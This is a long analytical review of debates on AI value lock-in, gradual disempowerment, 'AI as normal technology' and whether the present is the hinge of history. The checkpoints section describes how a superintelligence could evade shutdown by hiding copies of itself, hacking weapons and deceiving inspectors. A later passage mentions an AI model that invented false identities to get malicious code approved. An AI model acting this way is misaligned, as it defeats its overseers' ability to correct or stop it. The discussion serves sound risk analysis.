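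The last is defence-dominance, in which holding territory is much easier than conquering it. If this were true of star systems, whoever claimed them first could keep them for ever. Letting the first to arrive keep them would favour the most powerful groups at the time, and auctioning them would favour the richest. This could matter soon after an intelligence explosion, because MacAskill estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to every other galaxy, would take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours.

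In November 2026, Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter announced a podcast on whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space, since SpaceX might give it about 99% of the world's launch capacity once the Starship rocket is flying. The speakers also consider how rivals could fight back by jamming, hacking or attacking launch sites. Even if defence is easy between stars, it may be hard in Earth orbit, so an early lead in launches would not automatically become permanent.

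There is some evidence that values can outlast their causes even without AI. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should have, cites research that traces present differences in values to historical events whose institutions disappeared long ago. This research falls far short of showing that anything could last a million years.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers could extend their power in stages, without a million-year plan at the start. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each term is twice as long as the last, ten terms add up to 10,230 years and twenty to about 10.5 million.

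The process depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If every term carried a 10% risk, the leaders would have a 35% chance of completing ten terms and a 12% chance of completing twenty, and they would almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk began at 10% and halved with each term, they would have about an 81% chance of never falling. Even a constant 10% risk per term requires the yearly risk to halve each term, because each term is twice as long as the last. Past regimes did not sustain that decline, but MacAskill offers his mechanisms as reasons to think a future regime might.

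The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to start such a process. He suggests that the founders of the United States might have started one, if America wins the race to superintelligence and then builds AI institutions on liberal principles. A gradual lock-in would be easier to begin than a sudden one, but also easier to stop early, because the hold on power would start out weak and other people would have some years to break it.

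### A third of the variance

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. Suppose, for simplicity, that the far future will be worth either 1 or 0, with even odds. The variance is 0.25. Now suppose that by 2100 events will have moved the chance of the good future to either 79% or 21%. In both cases the variance is 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.17, which is a third less. On this estimate, events this century would shift the odds heavily but leave about two-thirds of the variance unresolved.

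He attributes most of the fall in variance to causes other than extinction and AI takeover, so he thinks people who work only on those two dangers are missing more than half of what is at stake. The figure is his judgement, and nobody has measured anything like it. It also describes how much will be settled, not how much anyone can influence. If the outcome depended entirely on whether attackers or defenders happened to have the advantage in space, the variance could fall sharply without any decision having made a difference.

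MacAskill's case for expecting this so soon begins with AGI. In August 2025 he cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition. He had earlier argued that the present is probably not the hinge of history, but he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that much better evidence about AI had helped to change his mind. He also expects leaders to have a respectable reason to increase their control. If an intelligence explosion makes biological weapons easy to build, mass surveillance may save lives, but it would also help the government that runs it stay in power.

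### Which present choices would matter

Who controls the first AGI would matter a great deal if a small lead turned into a decisive one. MacAskill thinks this is fairly likely, because AI that improves AI would widen the leader's advantage. A country might then become dominant without setting out to conquer anyone. People would have to decide before then who may command the most capable systems and whether anyone can refuse an order to misuse them.

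The goals given to early AI systems could matter even if no one seizes power. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments handing decisions about resources to AI whose objectives reflect the values of one moment. Those objectives would be incomplete, as any list of human values is, and the systems might still follow them after people's moral views had changed. If governments had done this in 1800, the systems might still be enforcing laws that allowed slavery.

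One safeguard is to let later people amend the rules. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that AI may perpetuate today's moral defects if developers do not build it to update as society's values change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But a right to amend the rules would mean little if the institution also designed the voters, so whoever wrote its constitution would have to protect the ways in which people come to disagree with it, as well as their right to vote.

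Countries might also limit their own future choices. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note that advanced AI could let a country make an irrevocable promise to retaliate against an attack, even if doing so would hurt the country itself. This would not require a world government. A frightened leader could commit later generations to a war they would not have chosen.

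### From possible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues say they mostly argue about what will be feasible, and only briefly about what people will do. They allow that almost nobody may want an institution they could never change. They also allow that most people might reach similar moral views after enough thought, in which case it would matter much less who got power first.

Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a blog post about MacAskill's earlier book, identifies three contentious claims in his argument: that society is fairly easy to change now, that people can shape its future values, and that it will become rigid later. *AGI and Lock-in* mainly supports the third claim. Advocates of urgency still have to show that people today can affect what becomes fixed, and in which direction.

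If there is some fixed chance each year that society enters a state it will never leave, through dictatorship or any other cause, it will eventually enter one. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability is about 63% after a thousand years and over 99.99% after ten thousand. This is a good reason to expect lock-in some day, but at the same rate the probability by 2100 is only about 7%. The case for existential urgency depends on the annual chance being much higher in the next few decades.

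MacAskill argues that AI will be used to entrench values, because rulers have so often tried to entrench their own. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them. In England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. The English case also shows why such attempts have usually failed, since Mary's policy did not long survive her. It remains uncertain whether AI would remove enough of the old obstacles, and whether anyone would first become powerful enough to use it to entrench their values.

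### Hanson, Karnofsky and the cost of control

In July 2021, Holden Karnofsky suggested that "digital people", minds running on computers, could make a society stable for tens of billions of years. Their rulers could program a virtual world to reset itself whenever someone was about to remove them from power. Within weeks, the economist Robin Hanson argued in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021) that such a world would be "crazy expensive". He expected digital people to do most of the economy's real work, including maintaining the computers they ran on. If a ruler replaced them with copies from generations ago, the copies would know how to use only obsolete equipment. Hanson added that spies and censorship would raise the cost further, and that societies without them would outcompete those that used them.

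Hanson made two exceptions that he does worry about: a world government and places that are much easier to defend than to attack. In the comments under Hanson's post, Karnofsky answered that some kinds of control may put a society at little competitive disadvantage, since modern states have differed enormously in ideology and respect for human rights without falling far behind each other economically or militarily. Hanson replied that Karnofsky still needed to show why a world government or a strong defensive advantage was likely, and that digital life had little to do with it. Karnofsky disagreed, pointing out that a virtual world could reset its people's minds and keep the results of their research, which would reduce the disadvantage.

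Hanson's point about expense is persuasive where societies compete, and that expense limits what resets and censorship can achieve. But the two men largely agreed on the conditions that would make lock-in most dangerous, and disagreed about how likely those conditions are.

That November, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) named lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his case. He accepted that competition might keep the world changing, but gave three reasons why the competition might stop. The first country with advanced AI could quickly gain the equivalent of centuries of technological progress, the great powers might divide up the galaxy by agreement, or settlements in space might be easy to defend.

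Karnofsky also argued that much of his case would hold without lock-in, because this century could still be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something else. He described two futures besides lock-in, one in which competition fills the galaxy with the most aggressive and hard-working beings, and one that stays free and unpredictable. If this century determines which of the three happens, he thinks it matters enormously even if nobody locks in any values. This is a strong reply to the objection that competition makes present choices irrelevant, but making it means giving up the more specific claim that people now can choose which values will last.

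Hanson returned to the subject in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He observed that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and still change their values, and that software decays even though it never dies. Immortality alone therefore does little to show that values will last. He wrote that for values to last, some power has to keep its own values stable and also take over the world, and he doubts that any AI project could get that far ahead of everyone else. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled makes a widening lead somewhat more plausible than it was in 2022, but a doubling is still far short of a lead that would let one company or country overpower all the others.

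The proposals for resets and votes are a partial answer to Hanson's point about drift. Firms change because new people with new aims replace the founders, and an institution that could bring back its founders' minds would avoid this. But it would be vulnerable to any rivals, because minds that avoid new ideas may also miss new threats. The safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* therefore work best for an institution that is already dominant.

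Distance raises a similar worry. In a comment on MacAskill's summary of his essay, a reader objects that star systems could not stay in close enough contact to keep their cultures from drifting apart. Finnveden and colleagues had already argued that each expedition could stay faithful to its values without hearing from the rest, if all of them carried the same exactly preserved values and a procedure for settling disputes. This answer holds only if the safeguards against drift work in each place separately.

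Another objection is that dictatorships are bad at learning. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) argues that officials falsify figures when their careers depend on them, and that machine learning trained on those figures will repeat the errors. Without open criticism, the errors compound. AI officials with no careers to protect might report more honestly, but they could still inherit a ruler's mistaken beliefs. Poor learning makes a regime less likely to become dominant. The objection is weaker against a regime that is already dominant, since a government without rivals can make many mistakes and survive.

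Even if moral reflection led everyone to the same conclusions, a great deal would still depend on whether those in power were willing to change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues accept that it would not matter which institution first became dominant, as long as it pursued philosophy wherever it led. But an institution that refused to reflect could keep its original values.

Hanson's most uncomfortable objection is to the remedies in MacAskill's book, which recommends a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible, and some limits on competition, such as international rules against any one country becoming too populous. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to fix some institutions in place to stop worse values from taking hold. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to impose such limits on the whole world would also be strong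 enough to impose its own values. Even if its founders meant to keep the future open, a later ruler could use it to fix their own values in place.

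## The case that AI can be steered step by step, with no single deciding moment

Some people expect AI to change the world through many decisions by companies, regulators, courts and users, and think people will be able to revise most of these decisions if they turn out badly. They therefore see no need for an authority that guards the long-run future. If they are right, AI still matters enormously, but few mistakes last and waiting usually does little harm, so the claim of existential urgency fails.

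The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean minor. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that people need drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs to stay in control of it.

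### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, skills and ways of organising work. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up invention, but each later stage has its own speed limit.

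People who make this case cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors and generators made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also required them to hire, train and manage people differently.

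Safety concerns slow the spread of AI further. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 kinds of software that help officials and firms make decisions about individuals, such as tools that estimate criminal risk, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

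Even where little can go wrong, people may have access to AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a September 2025 guide to their ideas, published in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. These figures predate the far more capable agents of 2026, so they are better evidence that access differs from use than they are for any forecast.

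Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it, so society has many chances to shape the result. They think this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many limits on what it can do lie outside the AI. For example, a better model cannot make patients in a drug trial respond sooner, and it should not be able to give itself access to a bank's accounts.

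The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. This forecast could be wrong, but the distinction between invention and diffusion is weakest inside AI companies, because a company can use its own models for research without getting a regulator's approval or persuading hesitant customers. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that automation would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands, starting within a year or two.

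Slow diffusion also limits some harms more than others. A hospital has to change how it works before AI can help its patients, but a criminal can use AI to attack the hospital even if the hospital uses none. Narayanan and Kapoor propose better defences against such attacks.

### Correcting mistakes after they appear

Narayanan and Kapoor give good examples of societies correcting mistakes made with automated systems. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, expanded aggressively and had a worse safety record than its cautious rival Waymo. Cruise lost its licence, fell behind and closed down. Narayanan and Kapoor think its poor safety helped to cause its failure, which would mean that the market and the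 regulators both penalised poor safety.

They also give social media as an example that went badly. Critics have blamed its recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Correction works best when people can see a harm and trace it to a product, as they can when a car hits someone. Some of the harms people fear most from AI, such as a slow loss of trust in institutions, are more like those of social media, which are hard to see and trace.

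Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to aim for resilience, meaning society's ability to take a shock and keep working. They recommend that governments hire more technical experts, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and help defenders adopt AI. These measures would be useful whether or not superintelligence is coming. They also favour open models and competition between many developers, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to promote such openness cautiously and be ready to change course.

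They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, so the restrictions would have to become ever harsher. If everyone relied on the same few models, a flaw in one could affect everybody, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows. A small group with sole control of the best AI would also be dangerous. Hanson has a similar worry about any authority strong enough to keep the future open.

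But openness can be irreversible too. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall every copy. A government that promotes open models and later decides they are too dangerous can stop new releases, but it can't undo the old ones. Keeping options open sometimes means delaying a step. The think tank RAND has proposed a strategy on these lines for the United States, according to Clark in *Import AI 473*. The country would spend money now to preserve its "Freedom of Action", because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown.

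### The record of long-range prediction

In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and took this as evidence for a law of accelerating technological change. He later extended the law to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces such predictions from Adams to the present. In 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote that a technological "singularity" was certain, though nobody could yet say what would bring it about. Ten years later he added that competition would drive people towards it, because whoever built superintelligent machines first would gain so much. The inventor Ray Kurzweil admitted that progress in each technology eventually slows, but argued that a new technology always takes over and improves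 faster. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s and calls this humanity's "destiny".

Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how history works, so knowing more about computers will not settle the question. They distinguish those who think the transformation is inevitable from those, like Bostrom, who think it is likely. Bostrom's claim depends on present trends continuing and superintelligence being possible, and he guarantees neither.

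Adams's failed forecast is a good reason to distrust anyone who treats a curve as a law, but a weaker reason to dismiss forecasts for the next few years, which rely on measurements of existing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* "eerily accurate", though they say his predictions about society were mostly wrong. This fits their view that the effects of AI are harder to foresee than its abilities.

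The historical argument also weakens the case for existential urgency less than it might seem to, because that case and the hope of steering AI step by step both require the outcome to depend on people's choices.

### The Checkpoints Argument

Many critics hold that a dangerous AI could never get far because people would have many chances to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent and all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues combine several versions of this view into a formal argument, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

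1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, its development would have to pass several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include whether people build it at all, whether they give up control of the resources it needs, whether they fully automate the economy, whether they give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether they shut it down once it becomes threatening.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

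The conclusion is that people can prevent an existential threat from superintelligence by making the right decisions at these points.

Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, much as people need plants to supply oxygen, and so would have reason to keep people alive. They said this would change only in a fully automated economy, and that people would have many chances to reconsider before building one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a murderous AI and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

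Swoboda and colleagues think the argument fails for every checkpoint after the AI exists. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. They find the decision not to build it more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, and then everyone able to build one would have to hold back. They doubt that either will happen, partly because no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Companies have since paused some training, which makes restraint look more possible, but they did so separately and briefly, without an agreement that binds every developer.

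This verdict depends on how capable the AI is. The first systems able to cause a catastrophe might be only somewhat better than people at a few things, and the later checkpoints could be useful against such systems.

Having several checkpoints helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of five checkpoints would stop a dangerous system half the time. If their failures were independent, the system would get past all five only about 3% of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). But one cause could defeat them all, such as an AI that deceives everyone who inspects it, or a rival country that nobody dares to fall behind. Five checkpoints would then be hardly better than one, because the system would get past all of them close to 50% of the time.

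### How small steps can become irreversible

Many small decisions together might settle the future, even if no single one does. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, in which AI abruptly takes over, from "accumulative" risk, in which lesser harms build up until society collapses and cannot recover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her main scenario, in which AI manipulates people, makes cyberattacks and biological attacks easier, extends surveillance, disrupts the economy and erodes rights. Each harm leaves society less able to cope with the others. For instance, a government would find it harder to manage an epidemic if people had already stopped trusting officials and newspapers.

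Narayanan and Kapoor also worry more about accumulating harms than about a sudden takeover. They expect these harms to come mainly from people and companies pursuing their own interests, and consider them extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

According to Jedlička, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI becomes better than human experts in all three. Companies replace workers and then managers. AI produces more and more of what people read and watch. Governments let AI run the administration, which makes it more efficient but leaves citizens with no real part in it. All of this could happen without any AI rebelling or anyone intending it.

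The losses would reinforce one another. Governments have usually needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which has given ordinary people some power over the government. If governments could rely on machines for all three, citizens might still have a vote, but they would have little to bargain with if a government ignored it.

People could reverse any one of these steps fairly easily at first. A company that replaced its accountants with AI last year can hire them back. After twenty years there might be few trained accountants left to hire, and competitors who kept the AI would have lower costs. A country that gave up AI on its own would face the same problem with its rivals. Going back could therefore get harder every year, even though no particular year stood out as the last chance.

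Jedlička gives a historical example of choices that become harder to reverse in this way. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a long fight between railway companies over the distance between rails. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths until the Union's victory in the Civil War sped the spread of one of them. Every mile of track that companies laid afterwards made changing the width more expensive. Most such choices are harmless, and the railway example shows only that an ordinary decision can become very hard to undo.

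Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, so companies will want to keep people in charge. This is plausible for unreliable AI, but the argument is much weaker for AI that works well, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a person who has to approve everything an AI does tends either to approve things without checking them or to lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which cost less. Competition could still push companies to weaken these safeguards if they slowed work down much.

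### Would people resist?

Jedlička's August 2026 paper mainly criticizes these gradual scenarios. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it. The people in their scenarios watch their own decline and do very little about it.

That is hard to believe, because workers have resisted new machines before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička points out that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise, and that unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over its use. He also doubts that everyone would lose power in the same way, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions. Europe's stronger worker protections, for example,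 might soften the shock of losing jobs.

He proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI provokes reactions strong enough to change how people develop or govern it. This could happen before the AI exists. A prediction of disaster might then prevent the disaster, just as a rumour that a sound bank is failing can make it fail.

Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, but resistance can fail, and the machine-breakers did not stop the machines. He accepts that a government might crush a revolt and come out stronger, and that nobody can be sure society would correct itself when facing AI cleverer than people. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers. If machines could replace nearly all workers and soldiers, resistance would have far less force than it would have had a few years earlier. There may therefore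 be a deadline for resisting gradual disempowerment, and people could miss it because nothing dramatic happens when it passes.

### What happened in 2026

In late November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that none of the preconditions for an AI catastrophe had appeared. El Louadi wrote that sixty years after I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, nobody had observed an AI that kept improving itself, had strategic awareness, or was misaligned in a lethal way that developers could not fix. People had devised every major advance in the design of AI systems. Annual spending on research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on a well-known exam for AI models had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

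The exam scores are poor evidence, because gains have to shrink as models approach 100%. The sixty years without an explosion do not count for much either. Until very recently no computer could do useful AI research, so both believers and sceptics would have expected no explosion.

AI's part in AI research has changed most since then. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly thanks to AI, so a version of Good's feedback loop now exists, though people still do the most important parts of the work. The Anthropic model that invented false identities to get malicious code approved also fits badly with El Louadi's description of AI models as "narrow, statistically trained artefacts". He is still right that nobody has seen an AI improve itself for long without human help, or seen misalignment come close to killing everyone.

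The year's events also counted against a forecast that both sides had shared. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends in extinction or a permanent concentration of power. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, predicted that automating part of AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so", and that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. It is debatable whether a doubling is dramatic. But within about a year an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, so the second prediction was far too cautious, at least in mathematics.

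Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that none of this weakens their main claim, which is about AI's effects, not its abilities. They wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. But they admitted that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so METR's finding should count somewhat against them by their own standard.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They think people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. Contests between AI and teams of skilled forecasters can test this. If AI catches up with the best teams and then stays level, that will support the idea of a limit, but if it pulls clearly ahead, their prediction will have been wrong.

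Events in cybersecurity are harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI that finds software flaws to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems first. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking, and wanted them to use it to secure their software. In *Anthropic Mythos*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank (2026) judged that the model shifted the advantage towards attackers. Giving defenders the tool first was the kind of correction that Narayanan and Kapoor hope for, but it depended on one company's choice. About two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

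### Evidence that would separate the views

In their joint statement, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team call for measurements that would show early on which kind of future is coming. They already agree that the normal-technology view will have failed if, within the next decade, companies develop and deploy AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, only faster and more cheaply. That result would settle much of the dispute, but by the time anyone could confirm it, it might be too late to make much use of the knowledge.

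The speed of adoption would give an earlier sign. The number of users is a less useful measure of it than how many consequential decisions hospitals, banks and governments hand over to AI, and how soon after AI becomes able to make them. If these institutions typically wait for years of testing, the speed limits are real. Adoption also depends on reliability. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Both sides said in 2025 that they would not be very surprised if AI still could not dependably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. If agents become dependable much sooner, one of the main limits on adoption will be gone.

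Another sign is whether people act on warnings before serious harm occurs, even when doing so is expensive. The companies' pauses support the step-by-step view, but outsiders also need to see the warnings. Both camps agree that a rapid, secret rise in AI's abilities would be dangerous. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and whatever its reasons, that is a bad sign for the step-by-step view.

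The hardest test is whether people can withdraw a harmful system after they have come to depend on it. Cruise was an easy case, because few people needed its taxis when it lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. They use this to show how slowly institutions adopt new technology. That slowness gives people time to prepare for AI, but it could also keep them from removing a harmful system quickly, or at all.

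Kokotajlo's group now wants to create the conditions that Narayanan and Kapoor expect by default. In the group's new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people try to keep everything reversible. The plan would also make AI companies more open and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome both changes. But they believe society can already correct its course as it goes, while Kokotajlo's group thinks governments must first agree, within the next few years, to slow down.

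## Whether the present is likely to be the most influential time

Kokotajlo's group and its critics argue mostly from evidence about AI and society, but MacAskill raises a doubt in his 2020 paper on the hinge of history that hardly depends on such evidence. Civilisation could last for billions of years, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the people with the most influence over all of it were alive today. He argues that when an argument leads to that conclusion, the argument is more likely to be flawed than the conclusion is to be true.

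### Spending now or investing

MacAskill's interest in the question is practical, because someone who wants to improve the far future can either spend money on it now or invest the money for others to spend later. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. The world economy grows too, but if the fund's return is one percentage point higher than economic growth, its share of the economy still rises about sevenfold. Over billions of years, a delay of two centuries makes almost no difference. A patient donor therefore has a strong reason to wait, unless money does far more good now than it will later.

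MacAskill measures this difference by influentialness, the expected good from spending a unit of resources directly at a given time. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 forum post that he later turned into the paper, he calls one time more influential than another if a person who cares about the far future would rather give an extra unit of resources, for direct work only, to a like-minded person living at the first time than to one living at the second.

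The measure varies between people as well as over time. A farmer in the Central African Republic might live at the most influential time in history but have no access to its opportunities. Investing can also involve time as well as money. MacAskill includes time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists, people who want to do good for everyone alike.

### The argument from priors

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence for it. MacAskill bases his on the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people initially reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live. For example, Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so before anyone has heard a particular Scot's jokes, the chance that they are among the country's 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million.

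MacAskill reasons about influence in the same way. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, or ten million centuries. With only a billion people per century, ten thousand trillion people are still to come. If humanity also settles 0.1% of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, each with as many people, the total is about a trillion trillion. The chance that someone alive now is among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, which MacAskill compares to dealing three royal flushes in a row.

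Good evidence can overcome a small prior. Statisticians measure its strength with the Bayes factor, the number of times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In a much smaller future of a hundred trillion people, the prior would be one in a hundred million, and raising it to one in ten would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". When MacAskill wrote, the case for a time of perils or for lock-in through AI rested mainly on informal arguments, and he saw no reason to give them millions of times more weight than a good trial.

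He also finds the claim "fishy", not merely unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, but an ordinary jumble gives no reason to doubt the shuffle. If the cards come out in perfect order, the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled them. The equivalent explanation for the hinge claim is bad reasoning. People see the importance of current events more easily than that of events centuries away, and those who want more action on existential risk have a motive to overrate the importance of the present.

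People have believed before that they were living at a decisive time. The Qin dynasty philosopher Li Si told his ruler that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". In the 2019 post, MacAskill supposes that one century in a hundred would have looked decisive to the people living in it, even if it was not. On that assumption, the appearance of living at a decisive time multiplies the odds that it is one by at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000. He put his own probability that the present is the most influential time between 0.1% and 1%, and said the range felt "very made-up".

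That estimate treats every appearance of importance as equally good evidence. Li Si had reason to think that an empire depended on his ruler's choice, but not that humanity's survival did. The case about AI is more specific and partly testable, so its Bayes factor could be well above 100. It would still have to be enormous to overcome the smallest of these priors.

### Mogensen's reply

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes the prior itself, arguing in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit called this period the hinge of history because humanity might not survive it. The claim MacAskill considers is that people now are among the most influential of an astronomical number who will ever live, which can be true only if humanity survives. Anyone who knew that claim to be true could stop worrying about extinction, whereas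 Parfit's claim makes preventing extinction especially urgent.

Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. This allows for a real chance of extinction soon and changes the prior a great deal. Let N be the number of generations from now on, counting the present one. If people knew N, the prior probability that the present generation is the most influential of these would be 1/N. Since they don't know N, the correct prior is the average of 1/N over all possible values of N, weighted by their probabilities. This average, written E(1/N), is easy to confuse with 1/E(N), which is 1 divided by the average of N.

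Suppose there is a 10% chance that this generation is the last and a 90% chance that a trillion generations remain, including this one.

E(1/N) = (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000,000) ≈ 0.1

1/E(N) = 1 / [(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 1,000,000,000,000)] ≈ 0.000000000001

The prior probability that the present is the most influential time should be the average of 1/N, where N is the total number of generations, and this comes to about one in ten. Dividing one by the average of N instead gives a mistaken prior of about one in a trillion. The results differ because a small chance of a very short future hardly changes the average of N but largely determines the average of 1/N. In a very short future, the present generation has few or no successors who could be more influential.

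In his own example, Mogensen counts people instead of generations. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last, the prior that a given one of them is among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000. That is still small, but it is about thirteen trillion times MacAskill's figure. In a comment on a forum post about Mogensen's paper, Vasco Grilo applied the same method to centuries. He put the prior that this is the most important century at just under 1%, compared with less than one in a million trillion under the mistaken formula.

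MacAskill replied in a March 2020 addition to his 2019 post that the whole 10% in the example with generations comes from the case in which humanity dies out now. He is asking about the joint claim that this is the most influential century *and* that a vast future follows. People who believe in a time of perils should find the joint claim likely, since they think humanity will probably have such a future if it acts wisely now. But in the example, the joint claim's prior is still only about one in a trillion.

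Ord objected under the same post that a prior like this implies almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century, and that it is so low partly because it assumes humanity will last. Suppose the 10% risk is real and this generation can avoid it by choosing well. If it does, a trillion generations will owe their existence to that choice. It makes little sense to call the generation decisive if it fails and almost certainly not decisive if it succeeds. Keeping the tiny prior therefore means rejecting the 10% almost regardless of the evidence, and nobody would treat a measured risk, such as an asteroid on a collision course, that way.

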